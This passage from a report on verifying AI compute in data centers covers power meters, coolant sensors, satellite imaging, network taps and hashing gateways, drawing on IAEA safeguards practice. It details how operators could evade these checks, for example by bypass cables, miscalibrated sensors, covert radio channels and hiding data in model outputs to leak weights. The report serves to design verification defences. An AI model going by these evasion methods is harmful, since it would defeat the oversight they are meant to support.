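Satellites can take infrared images without the operator's help. Baker and colleagues suggest these images as a supplement, mainly for finding hidden data centers. Measuring how much computing a known site does would be harder, because most of its heat leaves in warm air, water vapor or water, which the camera barely records. For example, if a 100-megawatt site has a roof 200 meters square that is 5 K warmer than its surroundings, the roof radiates about 31 extra watts per square meter, or 1.2 megawatts in total.

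Sun, wind or a change in the cooling method could alter the roof's temperature while the computers did the same work. The thermal cameras on the US Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, so this roof would cover only about four pixels. Each satellite also passes over a site only once every 16 days. Such images might show that a large site is running, but they would be a poor way to estimate its power. An underground or underwater site might not show up at all.

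The electricity supplier's records are another possible source that is also outside the operator's building, but they usually cover the whole site. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) likewise estimates the electricity use of entire facilities, including cooling as well as computers. If a site that normally draws 100 megawatts runs a hidden 3-megawatt job for a week, its monthly total rises by only 0.7%, and a spell of hot weather could have the same effect. Records taken every few minutes would narrow down when the extra use occurred, but not which equipment caused it.

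The electricity supplier's meter also misses power that the operator generates on site. In an agreement between rival states, a government that wanted to cheat might order its electricity company to change the records, so the supplier is a better check on a company than on a state. Baker and colleagues suggest that documents from parts suppliers could also help reveal hidden sites, because data centers need many specialized parts besides AI chips.

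### Radio signals and sound

Changing currents in chips and cables produce weak electromagnetic signals, which Baker and colleagues also propose measuring. Gargiulo and Kulp's coil could distinguish training from inference, but it sat around one GPU's power cable. An antenna across the room would pick up many GPUs at once, so their result may not carry over.

A server's sound comes largely from its fans, which respond to temperature, so it measures power even less directly than the coolant does. The operator can also change the sound by setting the fan speed through the BMC.

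Radio and sound sensors could instead detect secret messages. An operator whose cables are all under observation might try to send results out by radio or sound. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes sensors that raise an alarm when servers emit suspicious signals but send the verifier nothing else, which would limit what the verifier could learn about the operator's confidential work.

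These secret channels are slow. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that one of the fastest methods demonstrated, which uses radio signals from a computer's memory, carried about 1,000 bits a second over 3 meters and 100 over 7 meters. Smuggling out 0.1% of the text that a 100,000-GPU cluster can produce would take at least 1.6 million bits a second. A short message, such as the answer to one important question, could still get through.

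Cankaya suggests blocking these channels with radio and acoustic noise. But the noise could also drown out the signals a verifier wanted to use to identify the work, so a site might have to choose between the two defenses.

### What traffic shows about training

Network traffic depends on how a job divides its work among GPUs, which a power meter can't measure. At each step of large-scale training, GPUs combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a full set of gradients as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 bytes per value, that is 140 gigabytes at every step. The actual traffic also depends on how the job splits up the model and combines the results.

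The best test on real training comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system for finding faults in rented clusters. It uses only flow records, which list the start time, duration and size of each transfer and the machines and switches involved, but not the contents.

The system first groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs working on separate jobs don't communicate. It then looks for pauses that separate one training step from the next. Finally, it examines transfer sizes. GPUs that hold successive parts of a model send each other transfers of the same size, while GPUs that combine gradients exchange larger amounts, split into transfers of various sizes.

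From one minute of records, the system identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs. In five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly classified every communicating pair. It also reconstructed the timeline of a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3%.

Network traffic may expose training even where batteries have smoothed out the power draw, because gradients still have to cross the network. Encrypting only the contents of the traffic wouldn't hide the training, since the monitoring system doesn't read them. An operator might send meaningless data between steps to hide the pauses, but this would use network capacity and could slow the training.

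However, the test was much easier than a verifier's task. The records came from the operator's own switches, and the researchers used the operator's map of which GPUs belonged to which server. All the jobs were training, and nobody had disguised them. The results therefore don't show how often the system would mistake inference for training, or how well it would work against a cheating operator.

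A verifier could also restrict traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inference could continue because text uses little data. At 1 gigabit a second, sending 140 gigabytes of gradients out of a group would take about 19 minutes, far too long to repeat at every training step.

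The weakness is that some training methods exchange updates less often. If groups exchanged them only once every 500 steps, those 19 minutes would add just over 2 seconds per step. Scher and Thiergart accept that progress in distributed training makes verification harder.

### Where taps can see the data

To collect its own traffic records, the verifier needs network taps, devices that copy the data on a cable. On optical fiber, a passive splitter can send part of the light down a second fiber without reading or changing the data. Copper is harder to tap because either the device has to receive the electrical signal and resend it, or the switch has to make a copy. According to Cankaya, either method would need help from the hardware's makers and at least a year before production could begin.

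The table gives Cankaya's cost estimates as a share of the data center's total cost. They exclude the cost of guarding the taps, and nobody had built the full system when Cankaya made them in April 2026.

| Position of the tap | What it can show | What it misses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Requests, commands and results | Work whose results stay inside | About 0.01% |
| Links to data storage | Models and data that GPUs load or save | Work on data already in the GPUs | 0.3–0.5% |
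| Optical links between GPUs | Gradients and other shared results | Work within one rack or group | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Traffic between the rack's GPUs | Work within one GPU | No estimate; probably high |

The missing copper links matter more as racks grow. A GB200 rack connects all 72 of its GPUs with copper. Cankaya expects that NVIDIA's future NVL576 rack could train a model comparable to the most advanced of early 2026 without sending gradients outside the rack. In Google's systems, more than 9,000 AI chips can work together before any data crosses the links between groups, so taps on those links alone could miss an entire training run.

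Baker and colleagues considered taps even closer to the chip, on its connections to memory or to other chips. These links carry terabytes a second, and the memory sits in the same package as the chip, so a tap would require redesigned hardware. Taps between servers would be easier, handling about 100 gigabytes a second, but that would still fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they would have to save random samples or process the data immediately.

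In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, the samples include kernels, the small programs that the GPUs run. The verifier reruns some of them on secure chips to check that each instruction does what the operator says. It then has to work out whether all the captured data fit the declared work, either by predicting the data from the declared code or by reconstructing the code from the data. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

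Encryption can make the contents of network traffic unreadable. In many systems the operator holds the keys and could later supply them to a secure cluster for checking. But NVIDIA's confidential-computing features can keep the keys inside protected hardware, where even the operator can't get them. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving these features off in normal operation if the keys can't be shared, but that would weaken the on-chip layer of their plan, which relies on them.

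### Fingerprints at the site boundary

Much less data crosses the site boundary. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs generating text at full speed would send out about 0.77 gigabits a second, which an ordinary network card can handle.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to hash this traffic. It would include an optical splitter so the operator could see every hash the verifier received and check that the gateway sent nothing else. Because an operator could hide messages in the timing of the data or in unused or random packet fields, the gateway would also release data on a fixed schedule and replace those fields. The operator and verifier would generate the replacement values together, so neither could choose them.

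The later checks would need only a random sample of the hashes, and a secure cluster would repeat the declared work behind each sampled hash. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

These checks work best if the same model and input always give the same output, but small rounding differences can change the words a model produces. If the verifier has to tolerate these differences, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step) by changing the wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 200,000-GPU cluster running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

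Repeating the computation exactly would close much of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce outputs on NVIDIA chips down to the last bit if the operator records details of the hardware and software. The exception is software that adds many results to the same number in an unpredictable order, because the order affects the rounding. The paper estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check enough samples for a site of any size.

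Even a perfect gateway would not detect hidden training while it was happening. It could catch the finished model on its way out, but an operator might keep the model inside and use it there.

### Can a tap keep up?

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a test of whether a 32-core server can hash data at 400 gigabits a second. The traffic came from another machine, not from a real tap or AI workloads. Two fast methods kept up when the data arrived in frames (the units a network sends data in) of 1,500 bytes or more. No method kept up with 64-byte frames, which arrive in far greater numbers. An operator might be able to overload such a tap with tiny frames, so the verifier would have to treat any gap in the hashes as suspicious.

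The two faster methods also have a security problem. Both use a secret key, and neither is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding different data with the same fingerprint. But the operator would need the key to check what the gateway sends to the verifier. Giving the operator the key later wouldn't solve this, because the operator could then look for false data that matches an old fingerprint. BLAKE3, which doesn't need a secret key, kept up only with frames of 9,000 bytes. AI data centers often use frames of that size, but some of their links now run at two or four times the speed tested. Amodo Design plans to try specialized chips, which may be faster.

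### Cameras that watch the equipment

Cameras reveal almost nothing about what a chip is computing, but most of the other sensors depend on them, because a tap misses data that leaves through an extra cable and a coolant meter misses heat that leaves through another pipe. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first count the chips and then install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues say cameras could also show whether someone had tampered with the verifier's equipment. They suggest tamper-evident cameras, like those the IAEA uses, and on-site checks.

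A camera can't show the inside of a closed server or a cable that builders put under the floor before the camera was installed. Baker and colleagues therefore propose inspections during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

### What apparently separate signals share

The next table assumes that the verifier owns the sensors and signs their readings, but relies on a single installation team, equipment supplier, clock and analysis program. "Alter" means that whoever controls one of these shared points could make the evidence misleading, and "interrupt" means that they could only stop it from arriving.

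| Signal | Operator's network | Shared clock | Electricity supply | Installer | Equipment supplier | Analysis software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Interrupt | Alter | Interrupt | Alter | Alter | Alter |
| Coolant sensors and thermal cameras | Interrupt | Alter | Interrupt | Alter | Alter | Alter |
| Radio and sound alarms | Interrupt | Little effect | Interrupt | Alter | Alter | Little effect |
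| Network taps | Interrupt | Alter | Interrupt | Alter | Alter | Alter |
| Cameras on the equipment | Interrupt | Alter | Interrupt | Alter | Alter | Alter, unless people watch the footage |
| Satellite images | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Alter |
| Electricity supplier's records | Separate | Separate | Alter, since the supplier writes them | Separate | Separate | Alter |

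Someone who controls the clock could make an old reading look current or shift the power readings so that they no longer line up with the network traffic, but can't change the measurements themselves. The analysis software is a greater risk because it can affect even the satellite images and the supplier's records, which otherwise share almost nothing with the sensors inside the building.

Cankaya proposes building each tap from several simple devices with parts from different supply chains, then comparing their hashes. If one device altered its results, its hash would not match the others. But the hashes would still match if the installer attached all the devices to the wrong cable.

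## How can a verifier protect its own sensors?

A verifier's sensors would spend years in the operator's building, mostly with none of the verifier's staff present. The IAEA works under the same conditions at nuclear plants, where it collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and relies on over 23,000 seals.

### A power meter for a nuclear reactor

The IAEA sometimes needs to know how much power a research reactor has produced, because a reactor that runs harder than declared can make extra plutonium. Its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes an instrument that measures the flow and temperature of the water in the reactor's main cooling loop and calculates the power from them. A verifier could calculate a rack's power the same way.

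The verifier's sensors sit on the operator's pipes. An IAEA guide for governments and plant operators describes how the agency protects these sensors. Each sensor has a cover, and its cables run through conduits to a sealed cabinet. These enclosures can't keep a determined person out, but anyone who opens one should leave visible damage, so engineers call them tamper-indicating. The plant supplies the electricity, and batteries in the cabinet take over if that supply fails.

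The agency also authenticates the data, usually with a cryptographic signature. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, say this has to happen before an adversary can modify the data. If a reading passed through the operator's controller first, the signature would prove only that nobody had changed it after it was signed. Each signed reading also includes a counter or timestamp, so the operator can't resend an old one.

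A seal is useful only if inspectors can tell it from a copy. The agency's metal seals have random scratches on the inside, which staff at headquarters compare with earlier images. Headquarters checks about 20,000 of these seals a year. A newer seal has a unique etched pattern that inspectors can check on site with photographs, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The agency's electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber eight times a second and records every opening. If someone opens the seal's housing, the seal erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. It has an emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, so that it can always erase the keys.

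### When the plant owns the instrument

The agency sometimes shares instruments with a plant or uses the plant's own. This saves money and can provide data the agency couldn't otherwise get. One such system is a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder as a plant processes it.

Tolk and Zendel write that when the agency shares an instrument, it must treat the partner as a potential adversary unless the agency's director general orders otherwise. They assume this adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can build exact copies of the enclosures, and can reach any cable outside them. Shared equipment therefore stays under seal, and the partner can't open it without the agency present, even if the equipment breaks down. Only the agency installs software updates.

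Under these rules, a verifier couldn't adopt a data center's existing circuit meters as they are. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. The verifier could still use the operator's own readings as additional information, as the agency does with data from equipment it doesn't trust.

It is hard to say how well these protections have worked. Tolk and Zendel write that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's data or equipment, and that without adequate protections the only valid answer is "I don't know". An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticizes the agency for adopting seals developed for domestic use in the United States with only very minor changes. The agency's seals have to resist tampering by a state, not just by the thieves and dishonest staff who are the main threat to domestic seals.

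### The missing recording at Karaj

Signing a recording doesn't prevent it from being lost. In June 2021, an apparent attack damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, Iran. The agency had four cameras there, all of which Iran removed. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage device were missing, Bloomberg (2021) reported. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the footage had vanished, according to Business Recorder, but Iran did not produce it.

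*UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021) reports that Iran agreed in December to let the IAEA install new cameras but would withhold their footage until its separate talks with world powers produced a broader agreement. Under an earlier arrangement, the storage media carried two seals, one from the IAEA and one from Iran's atomic energy organization (IAEA, 2021). The two seals should prevent either side from opening the media without the other noticing, but the media can still be lost.

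An operator could destroy a power meter's records in a fire and claim it was an accident. The verifier should therefore send signed readings out of the building as often as the agreement allows, or at least keep a second copy elsewhere on the site.

### Applying the same protections in a data center

The table applies the agency's main protections to three sensors a verifier might install.

| Protection | Power meter | Coolant sensor | Network tap |
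|---|---|---|---|
| Signing at the sensor | Sign inside the meter | Sign flow and temperatures in one sealed box | Sign each hash as the tap computes it |
| Sealed enclosure | Cover the meter and the cable where it is attached | Cover the sensors and the pipe around them | Cover the optical splitter and the computer that hashes the data |
| Own cables and backup power | A short sealed conduit and a small battery | Sealed conduits from each sensor and a small battery | Sealed fiber and a much larger battery |
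| Cameras | Watch the power panel and cable route | Watch the pipes and valves | Watch the fibers on both sides of the tap |
| Inspection after use | Test with a known electrical load | Compare with a portable flow meter | Send known data through it, then take some taps apart |

Inspectors can't take every device apart, so Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of the enclosures. Suppose a site has 1,000 sealed meters and the operator has tampered with ten. If inspectors examine 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would need to examine about 260.

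### How the operator could regain control

Even a sealed sensor with a valid signature can give false readings if the operator controls something the sensor depends on.

**Mounting point.** Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their current probe around all the positive wires feeding a GPU. If an installer left out one of six equal wires, the probe would miss a sixth of the current. If the return wires also went through the loop, their magnetic field would cancel most of the signal. An operator could falsify a coolant sensor's reading by warming the thermometer on the inlet pipe. In the earlier rack example, warming it by 6.4 K would make a 100-kilowatt rack appear to use only 60 kilowatts. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary who similarly places radiation sources or shielding near a detector.

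**Calibration.** The verifier should measure the pipe's inner diameter itself instead of relying on the operator's drawings. An ultrasonic sensor measures the water's speed, which the verifier multiplies by the pipe's cross-sectional area to get the flow. If the drawings give an inner diameter of 50 millimeters but the true figure is 55, the verifier will calculate only 83% of the true flow, and a 100-kilowatt rack will appear to use 83 kilowatts.

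A meter calculates energy by multiplying power by time. If its clock runs 5% slow, it reports 5% too little energy, although the verifier should notice the clock falling 72 minutes behind each day. A smaller error could still make a response to a challenge seem mistimed. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the operator and verifier each record the time when a hash arrives, so neither depends on the other's clock.

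The operator could cut a sensor's power while running a hidden job. A battery helps only until it runs out. One of the IAEA's camera systems can run for about 48 hours without outside power. The problem is worse for a tap that uses a passive splitter, because traffic keeps flowing after the tap's computer shuts down. A gateway that receives and resends the data avoids this, since cutting its power also cuts the connection.

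**Data link.** Signatures and encryption let a sensor use the operator's network safely, except that the operator can still block or delay the readings and might learn when the sensor is active. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary can detect a triggered measurement from the measuring equipment's electromagnetic emissions. An operator that could do this might pause its hidden job during each measurement, so a sensor that records continuously is safer.

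If the operator can change the program on the analysis computer that interprets the readings, it doesn't need to tamper with the sensor. The verifier should install every update itself and make sure that no hidden training is running when the reference recordings are made.

A verifier should keep a sensor's faults secret until it repairs them. The IAEA, for example, encrypts reports of battery failures because an adversary who knew about one could cut the main power while the battery wasn't working.

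### Power and data that bypass the sensor

An operator can bypass a sensor without tampering with it, by running an undeclared power cable around the meter or a hidden fiber around the network tap. The sensor's readings are then true but incomplete, even if the signature is valid and the seal is unbroken.

Backup generators can create the same problem. Data centers have legitimate reasons to keep them, and they usually connect to the building's wiring after the meter at the public grid connection, so that meter would miss any power they supply. A meter between the generators and the racks would measure power from any source, as long as every cable to the racks passed through it.

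The IAEA checks a plant's design to guard against hidden pipes and rooms. Inspectors may photograph the molds for concrete before builders fill them, then walk through the finished building with detailed plans, looking for anything the plans leave out. They return throughout the plant's life to check for changes. A laser scanner can compare a room with an earlier scan to within millimeters, and ground-penetrating radar can find buried structures. The agency also keeps a list of each plant's essential equipment and requires advance notice of changes to it. In a data center, the list might include transformers, generators, batteries and cooling pumps.

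A verifier could also ask the operator to switch off a metered circuit. Once any declared batteries are disconnected, everything on that circuit should stop, and a server that keeps running must have another power supply. This test is simple, but it interrupts the site's work and wouldn't reveal another supply that the operator had switched off beforehand.

Cameras help between inspections, but only if they have a clear view. The IAEA guide describes a toolbox that blocked part of a camera's view and was large enough to hold the nuclear material in the area being watched, so inspectors had to establish again what was there. In a server hall, a stack of shipping crates could similarly hide work on a cable.

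### The operator's fear of spying

The operator has reasons to distrust the verifier too. After the attack at Karaj, Iran alleged without evidence that saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras to plan it. The agency denied this but offered to let Iranian security and judiciary officials analyze a sample camera with IAEA inspectors present (IAEA, 2021). An Iranian spokesman told IRNA (2021) that Iran couldn't open the cameras without the agency's agreement. Grossi said other countries also routinely check new cameras, according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*.

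Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for AI sensors. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design, and the operator would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The operator could also limit how much data each device sent out. The verifier would need to make sure nobody altered a device during these checks, perhaps by watching the checks and adding each device's secret keys only afterward.

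The operator shouldn't see all the sensor's readings immediately. Every meter has errors, and an operator that learns them can exploit them. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and its meter reads 0.8% low. An operator that knew this could hide 800 kilowatts, enough for about 480 GPUs in racks like the GB200. Tolk and Zendel therefore advise against sharing data until the operator has made its declaration. Even then, a long series of readings could help the operator predict future errors, so some data may have to stay secret until the verifier recalibrates the meter.

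The hashes in the gateway design don't have this problem. A hash has no measurement error for the operator to exploit, so it is safe to let the operator see every hash the verifier receives.

### How much detail is too much?

A fast sensor is better at catching disguised training but may also reveal more about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. In others, attackers reconstructed users' text by learning which of a model's specialized parts, called experts, processed it. Not all of these attacks used a power probe, so they don't show how much a verifier's probe would reveal, but they do give an operator good reason to worry.

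A slower sensor is less risky but also less useful. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a site meter that averaged its readings over one second missed most ordinary training. But Gargiulo and Kulp's fast probe on a single GPU remained accurate at about 38,000 samples a second. A verifier could therefore add a filter that removes the faster signals before anything records them, and the operator could inspect the filter.

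The slower recording might still contain too much detail. If a GPU takes 80 milliseconds to run through a model's 80 layers, each layer takes one millisecond. The recording then has 38 samples per layer, which might be enough to count the layers. As of late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of whether a recording can be detailed enough to expose disguised training without revealing secrets such as the number of layers.

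Another option is to keep detailed readings on site and send out only the conclusions. IAEA inspectors already review data inside a nuclear plant when the state doesn't let it leave. In a data center, a sealed computer could analyze the current and send out one bit every five minutes, with 1 meaning that something looked wrong. At two bytes per sample, the slower recording from one GPU would come to about 6.6 gigabytes a day, while the conclusions would total 288 bits.

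If the verifier had secretly modified the computer, even 288 bits could be enough to leak an encryption key, because many keys are only 256 bits long. The operator could allow one bit a day instead, but the verifier would then learn about a violation more slowly. The verifier also has to trust a computer that stays in the operator's building.

Baker and colleagues suggest splitting control of a separate analysis cluster between the verifier and the operator. The verifier would supply, secure and run the computers, while the operator would supervise their use and control everything that left the room, including people, storage devices and radio signals. This would work best for recorded data that doesn't need immediate analysis. Continuous readings from thousands of GPUs would be harder to move to the cluster.

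### Costs and trials so far

The network gateway may be the cheapest design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on materials. Their estimate doesn't include the cost of monitoring the building, which the design requires.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips in data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years. The goal is a basic enclosure that data centers could start using within one to three years. A stronger version, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would erase the secret keys if someone tampered with it and could also permanently disable the AI chip. An operator would lose little if a false alarm erased a sensor's keys, but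 would find it much harder to accept one that disabled expensive chips.

Secure hardware also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 broke the security of an Intel module that had a high security certification. A verifier should expect some of its sensors to have flaws too, and would need a safe way to update or replace them.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested what a real probe could detect on a real GPU, but not whether the probe could resist tampering. By late 2026, there appeared to be no published trial of a sealed, verifier-owned power meter, coolant sensor or network tap in a working AI data center, and no reliable estimate of the cost of installing and guarding all three across a large site.

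The number of devices could be a problem even if each one were cheap. Baker and colleagues think accurate monitoring might require a sensor for every AI chip, or millions in total. The IAEA counts 400 sensors worldwide, not including its cameras. At one sensor per chip, a site with 83,000 GPUs, like Meta's, would need about 200 times as many. Using one sensor per 72-GPU rack would reduce the site's total to about 1,150, but a hidden job on a few GPUs would be harder to detect in a whole rack's readings.
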